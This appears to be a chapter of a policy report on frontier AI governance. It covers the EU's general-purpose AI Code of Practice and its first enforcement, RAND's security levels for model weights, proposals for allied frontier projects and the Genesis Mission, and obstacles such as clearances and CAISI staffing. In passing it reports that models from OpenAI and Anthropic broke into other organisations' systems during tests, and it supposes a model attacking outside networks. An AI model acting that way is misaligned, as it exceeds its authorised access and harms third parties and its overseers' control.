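The rule on outside evaluation changed considerably during drafting. The Act requires developers to test their models, but not to use outside testers. Under the first draft, companies were to enable independent expert assessment where appropriate, which left much of the decision to them.

The third draft was stricter, requiring companies to obtain an external assessment of a model's systemic risks before releasing it, unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained that these assessments were burdensome.

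The final text still requires outside evaluation, but only of the model. A full risk assessment would also cover matters such as whether the company's safeguards are adequate and whether its reasoning is sound. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the full process, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any.

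The narrower task is closer to what the industry wanted, but others also sent comments, and the change alone does not show whose arguments the experts accepted. The industry did not get the requirement removed. The exception for failed searches made some sense in 2025, when few organisations could do this work. It would be harder for a leading developer to use now that OpenAI has signed up four outside assessors and Anthropic has given METR's staff access to its systems.

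### How much the final text leaves open

The safety chapter gives companies a lot of freedom. For example, it lists optional safeguards, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces. A company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, monitor what users ask, train the model to refuse some requests, or give vetted users access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Some of the code needs explaining even to the companies that signed it. Under Commitment 8, a developer must assign four responsibilities for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the system functions. These resemble the layers in the White House accord. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October 2026 when the code was 15 months old, analyses the commitment's wording, compares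 it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist.

### What a signature does

The code creates no legal duties of its own. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how this affects companies:

| | Company that signs | Company that does not |
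|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All of them | All of them |
| How it shows compliance | It follows the code | It explains its own measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's |
| What the AI Office focuses on | Whether the company keeps to the code | Whether the company's measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and model access | Fewer | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |

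Signatories can also expect fewer audits, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and perhaps smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). A company that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for those chapters. Any signatory can withdraw at any time.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than meeting a formal European standard. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a company that meets such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator starts by assuming that it has obeyed the law. The code does not give this presumption, so the AI Office could in principle find that a signatory had followed the code and still broken the Act, though that would be awkward after the Office had called the code adequate.

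### Who signed and who refused

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha (Euronews, 2025). Anthropic also signed. An earlier version of the Commission's list had 28 names. The latest, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission), has 21, with eight names gone and one added. None of the eight was a leading developer, and the list gives no reason for their absence.

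Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. TechInformed also reported that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies. No well-known Chinese developer has joined since.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and that some measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Act*. Fourteen months later, Mark Zuckerberg signed the White House accord for Meta. The accord is much shorter and does not mention copyright, so Meta may have had fewer objections to it. But signing it was also less risky, because no regulator checks whether companies comply.

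### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. The AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers explained how they assessed risks and officials suggested improvements. It still prefers to start with these dialogues, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

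On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained stronger powers to demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

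The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the requests that weekend.

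One set of requests covered safety and security, including outside evaluation and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". A model developer can be fined just for refusing to answer, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The title could suggest that an answer was optional, because the Act's separate rules for AI products let a company decline a simple request.

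The requests came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests over the summer. On 1 September, the Commission told reporters that it was in close contact with both companies and took the incidents very seriously, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

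Model evaluations are at an earlier stage. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and has been discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). As of early December, it does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation, a fine or a recall under the rules for general-purpose models. No developer is known to have challenged a request in court. Four months is a short time for a regulator, so it is hard to judge from this record how tough the Commission will be.

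The AI Office may also be short of staff. The think tank Pour Demain judged its planned staffing and budget too small for its job and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and national authorities, and the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate has become the office's lead scientific adviser. People who work with AI developers can also report violations through a confidential channel. These reports could be especially useful to a small office because employees know about problems that would take inspectors months to find.

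### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus. The new law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the duties of general-purpose model developers or delay the AI Office's powers over them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms.

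The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) contains three other changes that affect how the code and the AI Office work.

First, the Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal decision. It now assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Lawmakers reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect". Companies can still rely on the code, but the change makes it less likely that a voluntary code will become law without a vote.

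The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. This does not guarantee any money, since the provision does not change the EU's normal budget process.

The largest change is that the AI Office now supervises products as well as models when the same company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, though there are some exceptions. AI Office officials can enter the company's European premises, copy records and question employees. A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. Breaking a binding commitment can lead to a fine, or to daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

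### Too weak or too strong

Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in June 2025, just before the final text appeared, that American companies were weakening the code. *Regulating AI Agents*, which cites their article, finds that the industry significantly shaped the code and that it gives developers considerable discretion. For example, a developer could choose the cheapest safeguards from the code's optional list and argue that it had complied.

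ALLAI has a different complaint, that established practice in AI safety is too narrowly technical and needs to be connected with the ethical, legal and social effects of AI. Developers' engineers are not the obvious people to do this, so a process that depends heavily on their knowledge may neglect harms that are hard to test for, such as threats to fundamental rights, even though the Commission counts those among the systemic risks.

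Defenders of the code can answer that independent experts wrote it and that companies lost some of the arguments, including the one over outside evaluators. A code also leaves companies discretion partly by design, to keep some of the flexibility of a pledge. This defence holds only if the AI Office is willing to tell a company that its choice was not good enough.

Meta and xAI think the code goes too far. The Trump administration has also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi reported. The Commission replies that the code is voluntary and adds nothing to the Act.

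That reply is legally correct but slightly oversimplified. The Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed the code compare their measures with it, so the code affects what Meta has to explain even though Meta refused to sign. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the text as close to a baseline for proving compliance. For example, the Act does not explicitly require outside evaluation, but the Commission could argue that it is now one of the up-to-date methods the Act does require. Meta could argue that lawmakers would have mentioned outside evaluators if they had wanted them. Only a court can settle this, and no such case is known.

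The claim that companies had to sign is weaker, because Meta did not sign and has kept selling in Europe. The only known consequence so far is that it may face more paperwork.

### What the law added

The clearest difference from a pledge is that a company cannot avoid the European rules by staying silent. When Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 White House commitments, they could only give a silent company a zero. In Europe, more than 30 companies that had published no training summary and avoided the dialogues received formal letters within a month of the Commission gaining its powers. The letters do not prove that any company became safer, and the second set dealt more with copyright and transparency than with dangerous models.

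The law also lets the AI Office require access to a model on the European market. AISI had no legal means to insist on access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it lost it before the model's release. But the AI Office still has to find people who can do as much with that access as AISI's staff, and companies may not give it the help with unreleased prototypes that they give to testers they trust. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. If developers now see each question as a possible step towards a fine, they may answer through lawyers and volunteer less information.

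The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models until two years after the Act entered into force. The White House got its accord signed in far less time.

The EU's powers also apply only to its own market. The Commission can make a developer withdraw a dangerous model from Europe, but a hacker elsewhere could still use the model to attack a European hospital. Most of the leading developers are American, so preventing such an attack would depend largely on the developer or the US government.

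## Proposals for larger joint projects

The EU's AI Act obliges developers to protect their most advanced models against theft, but a company acting alone would struggle to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Some researchers want governments to help guard model weights. Others want the United States and its allies to train frontier models together, or the US government to get companies the electricity and skilled immigrants they need. The existing project closest to these proposals is the Genesis Mission, an American programme for using AI in science.

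### Guarding weights against foreign states

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Some are cheap; for example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The report also defines five security levels, based on which attackers each level should stop.

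| Level | Attackers it should stop | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff need more than a password to log in |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
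| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in use by customers sit on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything below it. Level 3 calls for two independent layers of defence, level 4 for four and level 5 for eight.

The speed limit in level 4 works because weights are so large. Suppose that a model takes up one terabyte and that the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, enough for about 17,000 words of text. A thief who had beaten every other defence would still need almost four months to copy the model:

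10^12 bytes ÷ 10^5 bytes a second = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days

Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would get in the way of legitimate use without stopping thieves. They disagreed even more about the top levels in general. An expert might consider level 3 enough against anybody, while some believed that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

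RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two or three, using its own money. They estimate that level 5 would take five years or more, with active government support.

One reason is that companies lack some of the necessary powers. They can't run a counterintelligence service or set up a site with classified protections. Another is cost, because each extra layer of defence is more expensive than the last. A company that by itself paid for level 5 would also slow down its own researchers while its competitors carried on as before.

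Gekker and colleagues describe five kinds of partnership that could help:

- **Infrastructure:** companies use secure data centres, perhaps built to military specifications.
- **Knowledge:** government hackers attack a company's defences with methods that private testers cannot easily copy, then explain what they found.
- **Research:** the two sides work on long-term problems, such as new cryptography, that companies have little reason to fund.
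- **Regulation:** officials set security standards that are demanding but technically possible.
- **Finance:** the government pays part of the bill.

The American government has started work on standards. NIST has released draft recommendations for AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a workshop NIST held in July (NIST, 2026) includes talks on RAND's level 3 standard, a proposed level 5 standard and a framework from CAISI. Even with standards to follow, companies would still need someone to provide the buildings and the counterintelligence officers.

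### How the experts ranked partnerships

Gekker and colleagues asked experts to score possible priorities for AI security. Partnerships for large security investments came sixth in importance. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage came first, narrowly ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies.

The sixth place seems to rest on very few opinions. Experts marked each priority from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted a 5 into 100 points, a 4 into 10, a 3 into 1, a 2 into 0 and a 1 into −10. Partnerships averaged 38.5 points. The scoring workshop had 14 participants, and for a group of that size or smaller, only one set of marks fits both the average and the published spread. It consists of two 5s, three 4s and a 3:

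(2 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 1) ÷ 6 = 38.5

If one of those six people had given a 5 instead of a 4, partnerships would have come first, with 53.5 points, and a single change from a 5 to a 4 would have dropped them out of the top ten, with 23.5. The ranking is decent evidence that some well-informed people take partnerships seriously, but not that partnerships matter less than, say, secure computer code, which came fifth.

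Partnerships did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated by dividing importance by the effort required, then by the number of existing projects plus one. Partnerships scored 0.17. An online collection of security tools and guidance scored highest, at 2.29, although the experts considered it much less important. A small team can set up a website, whereas a secure data centre needs years of work and money from several budgets. The low score is a good reason to do the easier projects first, but those projects would not necessarily stop a foreign state.

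### Whether level 5 would come in time

The case for these partnerships depends most on whether there is enough time to finish them. A five-year project would have to survive at least one presidential election, and the theft of AI models may become far more dangerous before the project is finished. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a group of about 50 people from AI companies, government and the chip and data centre industries, expects that, unless something changes, AI will automate much of AI research before any developer reaches level 5.

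The group is doing the slow work in advance by writing a standard and building prototypes, so that American developers could switch to level 5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. This would let a company put off the worst inconvenience until the danger justified it. But somebody would have to pay for suitable buildings and hardware years before anyone knew whether they were needed, and companies tend to avoid that kind of spending.

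Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent the theft of know-how, meaning the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines this kind of theft. Such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A state that stole it would still need chips to train its own model, so a level 5 vault would slow a rival with few chips more than one with many.

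### A frontier project run with allies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the United States, its allies and leading companies go beyond protecting companies' models and train frontier models together.

Members could include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies would include chip firms such as Nvidia and TSMC and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The project would exclude China because of the risk of spying.

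People often call this sort of project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter jet programme is a better comparison, because AI has military uses and particle physics mostly doesn't. The United States leads the programme, a private contractor runs the work, and allies that pay more get more access and business. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

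The project would have five phases:

1. The governments agree on its structure, funding, site and private partners. They promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The partnership builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model, with thorough tests before, during and after training.
3. If this pilot works, the members pay for a larger cluster and a new model, and repeat the decision every year or two.
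4. Private and national frontier projects join.
5. The partnership negotiates monitoring agreements with rivals such as China, similar to those for nuclear weapons.

The members would buy the chips jointly but would not share control equally. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and to consult the others, who could object or leave. The cluster would be in the United States, under American security. Members would use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country would receive a copy of the weights and adapt it.

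Phase 4 would change the industry most. Belfield proposes that manufacturers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Older chips would go to licensed companies and public bodies once the partnership had moved to newer ones. Private frontier models would not be banned, but a developer that stayed outside the partnership could no longer compete at the frontier. It could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's model.

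Belfield prefers this to nationalisation, which could cost trillions of dollars if the government paid a fair price and would lead to lawsuits if it didn't. He also wants companies to take part willingly, which means letting them profit.

Chips also connect the partnership with the paper's other three institutions:

- Domestic rules would require developers to report large training runs, assess the risks and eventually get approval. A company that refused could not build up a large stock of advanced chips.
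- An International AI Agency would check that countries enforced such rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. It could inspect the partnership too.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would limit exports of the best chips to countries that met the agency's standards. Signing it might be a condition of joining the partnership.

The partnership could begin without the agency, but phase 4 would be hard to carry out unless governments firmly controlled who bought the chips.

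Belfield compares the allied project with private development and a purely American state project on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to the state project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate. The low ranking for feasibility looks right given that in 2026 the White House briefly asked developers not to let even Britain test new models before American officials had.

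The proposal's main assumption is that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power. If a new method let a small company train a frontier model on ordinary chips, controlling the newest chips would achieve little. Belfield acknowledges that his plans would then be much less compelling.

His argument that high costs might lead companies to welcome partners has also weakened. He expected a frontier cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but leading companies were already spending that much on infrastructure by late 2025, and investors were willing to fund it. Companies may still want help from governments, but probably not because they are short of money.

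### What companies cannot buy

Buchanan and Collins (2025), two former White House officials, argue in *The AI Grand Bargain* (*Foreign Affairs*, November/December) that American companies have abundant private money and have done very well with little help from the state, but are about to run into limits that money alone can't remove.

Electricity is the clearest example. Anthropic has estimated that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly as much as Argentina uses. A company can pay for a power station, but it still has to wait for environmental reviews, local permits and a connection to the grid. From 2005 to 2020, the United States added almost no net generating capacity. China has installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some months.

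Companies also depend on immigration policy. About 70% of the top AI researchers working in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad, according to a Georgetown University study that the essay cites. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the main type for skilled workers.

Buchanan and Collins also want the government to warn companies about foreign hackers and help them vet staff. In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI, teach officials how it works and deepen their safety testing with CAISI. Buchanan and Collins argue that officials may soon face hard choices, such as whether to restrict a technology that could let one person create a deadly virus, and that they can't choose well without understanding the technology.

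Their model is the American railways of the 19th century. Private companies planned and built most of the lines, while the government handled laws and permits and set safety rules for brakes and couplings. Unlike Belfield, they would leave frontier development with competing companies.

Both authors served under President Biden, and the essay is more favorable to his record than to President Trump's. Buchanan also discloses that he advises Anthropic, which would benefit from more power stations and visas. These interests may help explain why the essay is more detailed about what the government should give than about what companies should give back, though they don't make its figures wrong.

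The bargain depends most on companies having no other way to get what they need. If they have one, the government has little to trade, as it found with Pfizer during Operation Warp Speed. The essay's evidence on this is mixed. Amazon's chief executive has called power the "single biggest constraint" on AI, which suggests that companies would give up a lot for it. But they could build data centres in the Gulf states instead. The essay warns against this because a foreign government could then switch off systems that America relied on, and a company could use the possibility of building there to negotiate a better deal.

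### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It is building a shared platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory equipment, scientific data and AI models.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and supplied problems to work on, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories provide research facilities and scientists. Companies have promised $2.5 billion, mainly in computing time, access to models and similar help. That is up from the $800 million the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July across all its partners. Like Anthropic's credits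 for Project Glasswing, these contributions probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

Some of the new supercomputers are also joint projects. A Department of Energy (2026) presentation lists one built with the chip company AMD and two with Oracle and Nvidia.

After a year, the Genesis Mission has a working platform and many projects but few scientific results to judge. FedScoop (2026) reported that the Department of Energy showed the platform publicly on 22 July 2026, after several delays, and said that about 278 teams would get access. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and had chosen 297 projects by October. The mission aims to double the productivity of science, which is hard to measure. In *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls on Congress to insist on clearer goals.

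Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told FedScoop that funding limited its impact and that it could not succeed on the intended scale unless Congress adopted the mission as its own. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has also denied reports that his office was taking money from other research. A critic quoted by the American Institute of Physics complained that the administration was cancelling grants and firing scientists while promoting the mission.

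AI safety is at most a small part of Genesis, whose official aims are energy, scientific discovery and national security. The Department of Energy says the mission's consortium of companies and laboratories has four working groups, on AI models, data, computing and robotics. The AI models group covers "validation", or checking that models work properly, which may overlap with safety. Some of the national security projects may also overlap with it, but the department's published totals don't count safety research separately.

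The Genesis Mission is also much smaller than Belfield's project. The agencies and companies have together promised about $7.5 billion, while his cluster would cost hundreds of billions. Genesis mostly applies AI to scientific problems and leaves companies in charge of their frontier models. It does not speed up visas or grid connections, though some of its energy research might eventually lead to more power generation.

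It may be more useful as a foundation for level 5 security. Gekker and colleagues see the Energy Department as a good place to start because its sites already protect nuclear secrets, and they think the secure systems built for science could grow to support frontier AI. Five NNSA sites are in the consortium, so companies and weapons laboratories are already learning to work together. That could save time if a government later decided to protect a frontier model in the same way.

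### Should the state come closer?

Belfield's partnership would concentrate power more than the other plans. He accepts that it might reduce the number of leading Western projects from about four to one, which could also mean fewer ideas about how to build AI. He replies that rising costs are concentrating power anyway, and that several democracies would monitor the partnership, as would Congress and the courts.

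This is a better argument against a secret American project than against today's competition. If one developer behaves badly now, its customers and employees can go to another, but under phase 4 there might be no other developer. The allies' main protection would be their right to leave, which would protect them less after they had paid for a cluster in the United States. A company in Anthropic's position would also find it much harder to refuse a military use if it needed the partnership's chips.

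A second worry is that a large state project would speed up the international race. Belfield thinks a clear lead would slow it by giving the allies time for safety work. He also argues that a project with many members could not easily hide a training run or plan a surprise attack, so China would have less to fear. The partnership could also share some test results with China to reassure it.

That might work if China trusted the evidence. But the partnership would still try to keep the best chips from China indefinitely, and Belfield expects a rival facing such a lead to submit, negotiate or threaten force. Buchanan and Collins offer less reassurance because their essay is openly about beating China. Better security for model weights is the least provocative of the plans because it only prevents theft.

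All the plans would also use public resources to help some of the world's richest companies. Under Genesis, teams typically keep ownership of their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Buchanan and Collins say that companies, not citizens, should pay for new power. Gekker and colleagues defend subsidies for security measures that mainly protect the nation, and suggest tying government purchases to verified security levels.

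A subsidy is hard to justify for levels 3 and 4, because developers can afford them and a rule that applied to every company would stop a careless one from gaining an advantage. The case for a subsidy is stronger at level 5, where companies need some things they cannot buy. The government could still charge for providing these, or ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access for safety testers.

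The last objection is that outsiders would see less. Belfield points out that secrecy helped cause several panics in the Cold War, when American officials believed in "bomber" and "missile" gaps with the Soviet Union and few people could correct them. He recommends strong protection for whistleblowers, open argument inside the project and oversight by Congress and judges.

Level 5 would create this problem even if companies stayed independent. RAND's version includes supervised access for everyone and protection as strong as that for top secret intelligence. METR's evaluators at Anthropic might need security clearances and official permission to publish. They could still test a model by sending it questions, since customers could do that too, but they would have more trouble finding out how the company trained it and what worried its employees.

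## What keeps companies and governments apart

The proposals for larger joint projects depend on AI engineers and government specialists being able to work side by side, often on classified material. Slow security clearances, low federal pay, confusion within the government and fear of competition law make this difficult even in the smaller existing arrangements. But some distance is also useful, because it makes it easier for officials to criticise the companies they oversee.

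### Waiting for a clearance

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. Investigators look into an applicant's past, and another official then decides whether to trust the person. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives the average waits in 2026 for people employed by Defense Department contractors:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
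| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

President Trump's June order gives the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before trusted partners get it. A Top Secret clearance typically takes about eight months, so an engineer who applied at the start of those 30 days would usually still be waiting when they ended.

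Official figures look better at first. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts investigations for Top Secret and similar posts at 60 days, down from 157. But that average leaves out the slowest 10% of cases, while the 97 days in the table covers all of them. If both figures described the same applicants, investigations in the slowest tenth would take an average of:

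(97 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ 0.1 = 430 days

This is a rough estimate because the two groups overlap only partly. Many AI researchers have foreign relatives and have worked abroad, which gives investigators more to check. The backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by mid-year.

Other experts can't get a clearance because most clearances are open only to US citizens, and a significant share of the AI experts in America aren't citizens. Past drug use may disqualify or discourage others, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025).

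No AI company appears to have published how many of its employees hold security clearances. OpenAI does enough classified work to have a team that obtains clearances for its staff, which it describes in its job advertisement for a *Personnel Security Specialist*.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national reserve of AI experts. The government would clear them in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods in a crisis. Their jobs would be protected like those of military reservists. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, to create a similar pool of outside experts, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

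With a reserve, most of the waiting would happen before the crisis, but this would not help non-citizens. The reserve might also fail when the government needed it most. For example, if an OpenAI model were attacking outside networks, OpenAI would want its best engineers at its own offices.

Another remedy is to reduce what people need a clearance to know, as NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a shareable list of warning signs. The same idea could help companies check their own staff. Under a California law, an employer that commissions an investigative report on a job applicant must disclose the inquiry and let the applicant ask for a copy. A company that suspected an applicant of spying would therefore have to reveal its suspicions. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation. The June memorandum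 already tells agencies to offer help with vetting. But an honest applicant could lose a job over a mistake that neither they nor the employer was allowed to see.

### What companies keep from officials

Companies have secrets too. They may hide a model's new abilities from competitors and may hesitate to report an accident that would embarrass them.

*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes that companies publish how they intend their models to behave, along with evidence about the risks. More sensitive information would go to a government body, which would pass it to the agencies that needed it. For example, if an outside tester found that a model had become much better at hacking, the body would tell the Department of Homeland Security without making the finding public. Employees would also get a secure way to report a company that broke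 its commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their models' intended behaviour, which is the easy part. Confidential reporting has become harder since the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models. CSET suggests two bodies to receive the reports, and one is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that later sent Anthropic the letter. A company would be describing its worst problems to an office that could take its product off the market. Companies would probably say more if another agency received the reports, or if the law limited how officials could use them.

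### Pay, hiring rules and company shares

Meta hired one researcher, Ruoming Pang, from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). That is about 1,000 times the top annual salary at the US Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technologists for limited periods and advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000 when it began in December 2025.

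Few researchers get offers like that, and money isn't the only thing that attracts people. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce recruited from DeepMind and Microsoft within weeks. But the Institute for Law & AI concludes that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries, and that pay ceilings would probably prevent it anyway. It considers three ways to borrow people instead:

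| Route | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The outside employer can share the cost | For-profit companies can't take part |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Agencies can hire people from companies | They can't do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment | They can do a wider range of work | The outside employer can't share the cost |

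These are supposed to be the fast routes, but they routinely take three to six months.

Conflict-of-interest rules are another obstacle. Officials who own shares in a company could profit from favoring it, so they may have to sell the shares or stay out of decisions that affect the company. Many AI experts hold shares or options in their employers. An expert who sold them to take a government posting of a few months could lose far more than the government would pay. Some restrictions also continue after the posting ends.

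The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress either create a new hiring route for AI emergencies or open the Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards. The second option would largely solve the pay problem, because engineers could keep their company salaries while working for the public. That might be acceptable for a few weeks of repairing hacked systems, but it would be a bad way to staff CAISI, which has to judge the companies' products.

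### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He was out within days.

Accounts differ on why Burns was dropped. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reports that unnamed officials told reporters nobody had informed them of the appointment. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

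Anthropic was suing the government at the time because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. It had also hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI. Goldman writes that these hires may have worsened the company's relations with Trump's technology advisers.

Whatever the actual motive, there was a reasonable objection to Burns. He had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which in April were the only American developers known to have testing agreements with CAISI. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer, but if Burns had stayed out of decisions about both companies, he would have missed much of the centre's most important work.

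The same experience also made him useful. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a government that rules out their former employees will have trouble finding a director who has worked on such a model. Barring them from judging their old employer for a year or two would exclude far fewer of them than a test of political loyalty would, and candidates would know about the rule before they applied.

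Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who came from the research nonprofit MITRE and had led the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a Commerce official called the appointment temporary from the start, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. It had not named one by early November, according to the Associated Press.

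In March *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, had already called for Congress to give CAISI more money and for the centre to be protected from political turnover. Representative Jay Obernolte is sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law and thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A law could set the director's qualifications and term of office. It would make a removal like Burns's harder and more visible, but it could not guarantee that the White House would listen to the director.

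### Cuts at the cyber defence agency

CISA helps defend power companies, water utilities and other essential services against hackers. It lost about a third of its staff after the start of 2025, through buyouts and budget cuts. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* traces this partly to Trump's anger at a former director, Chris Krebs, for saying the 2020 election was secure. Trump's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, about a quarter of the staff.

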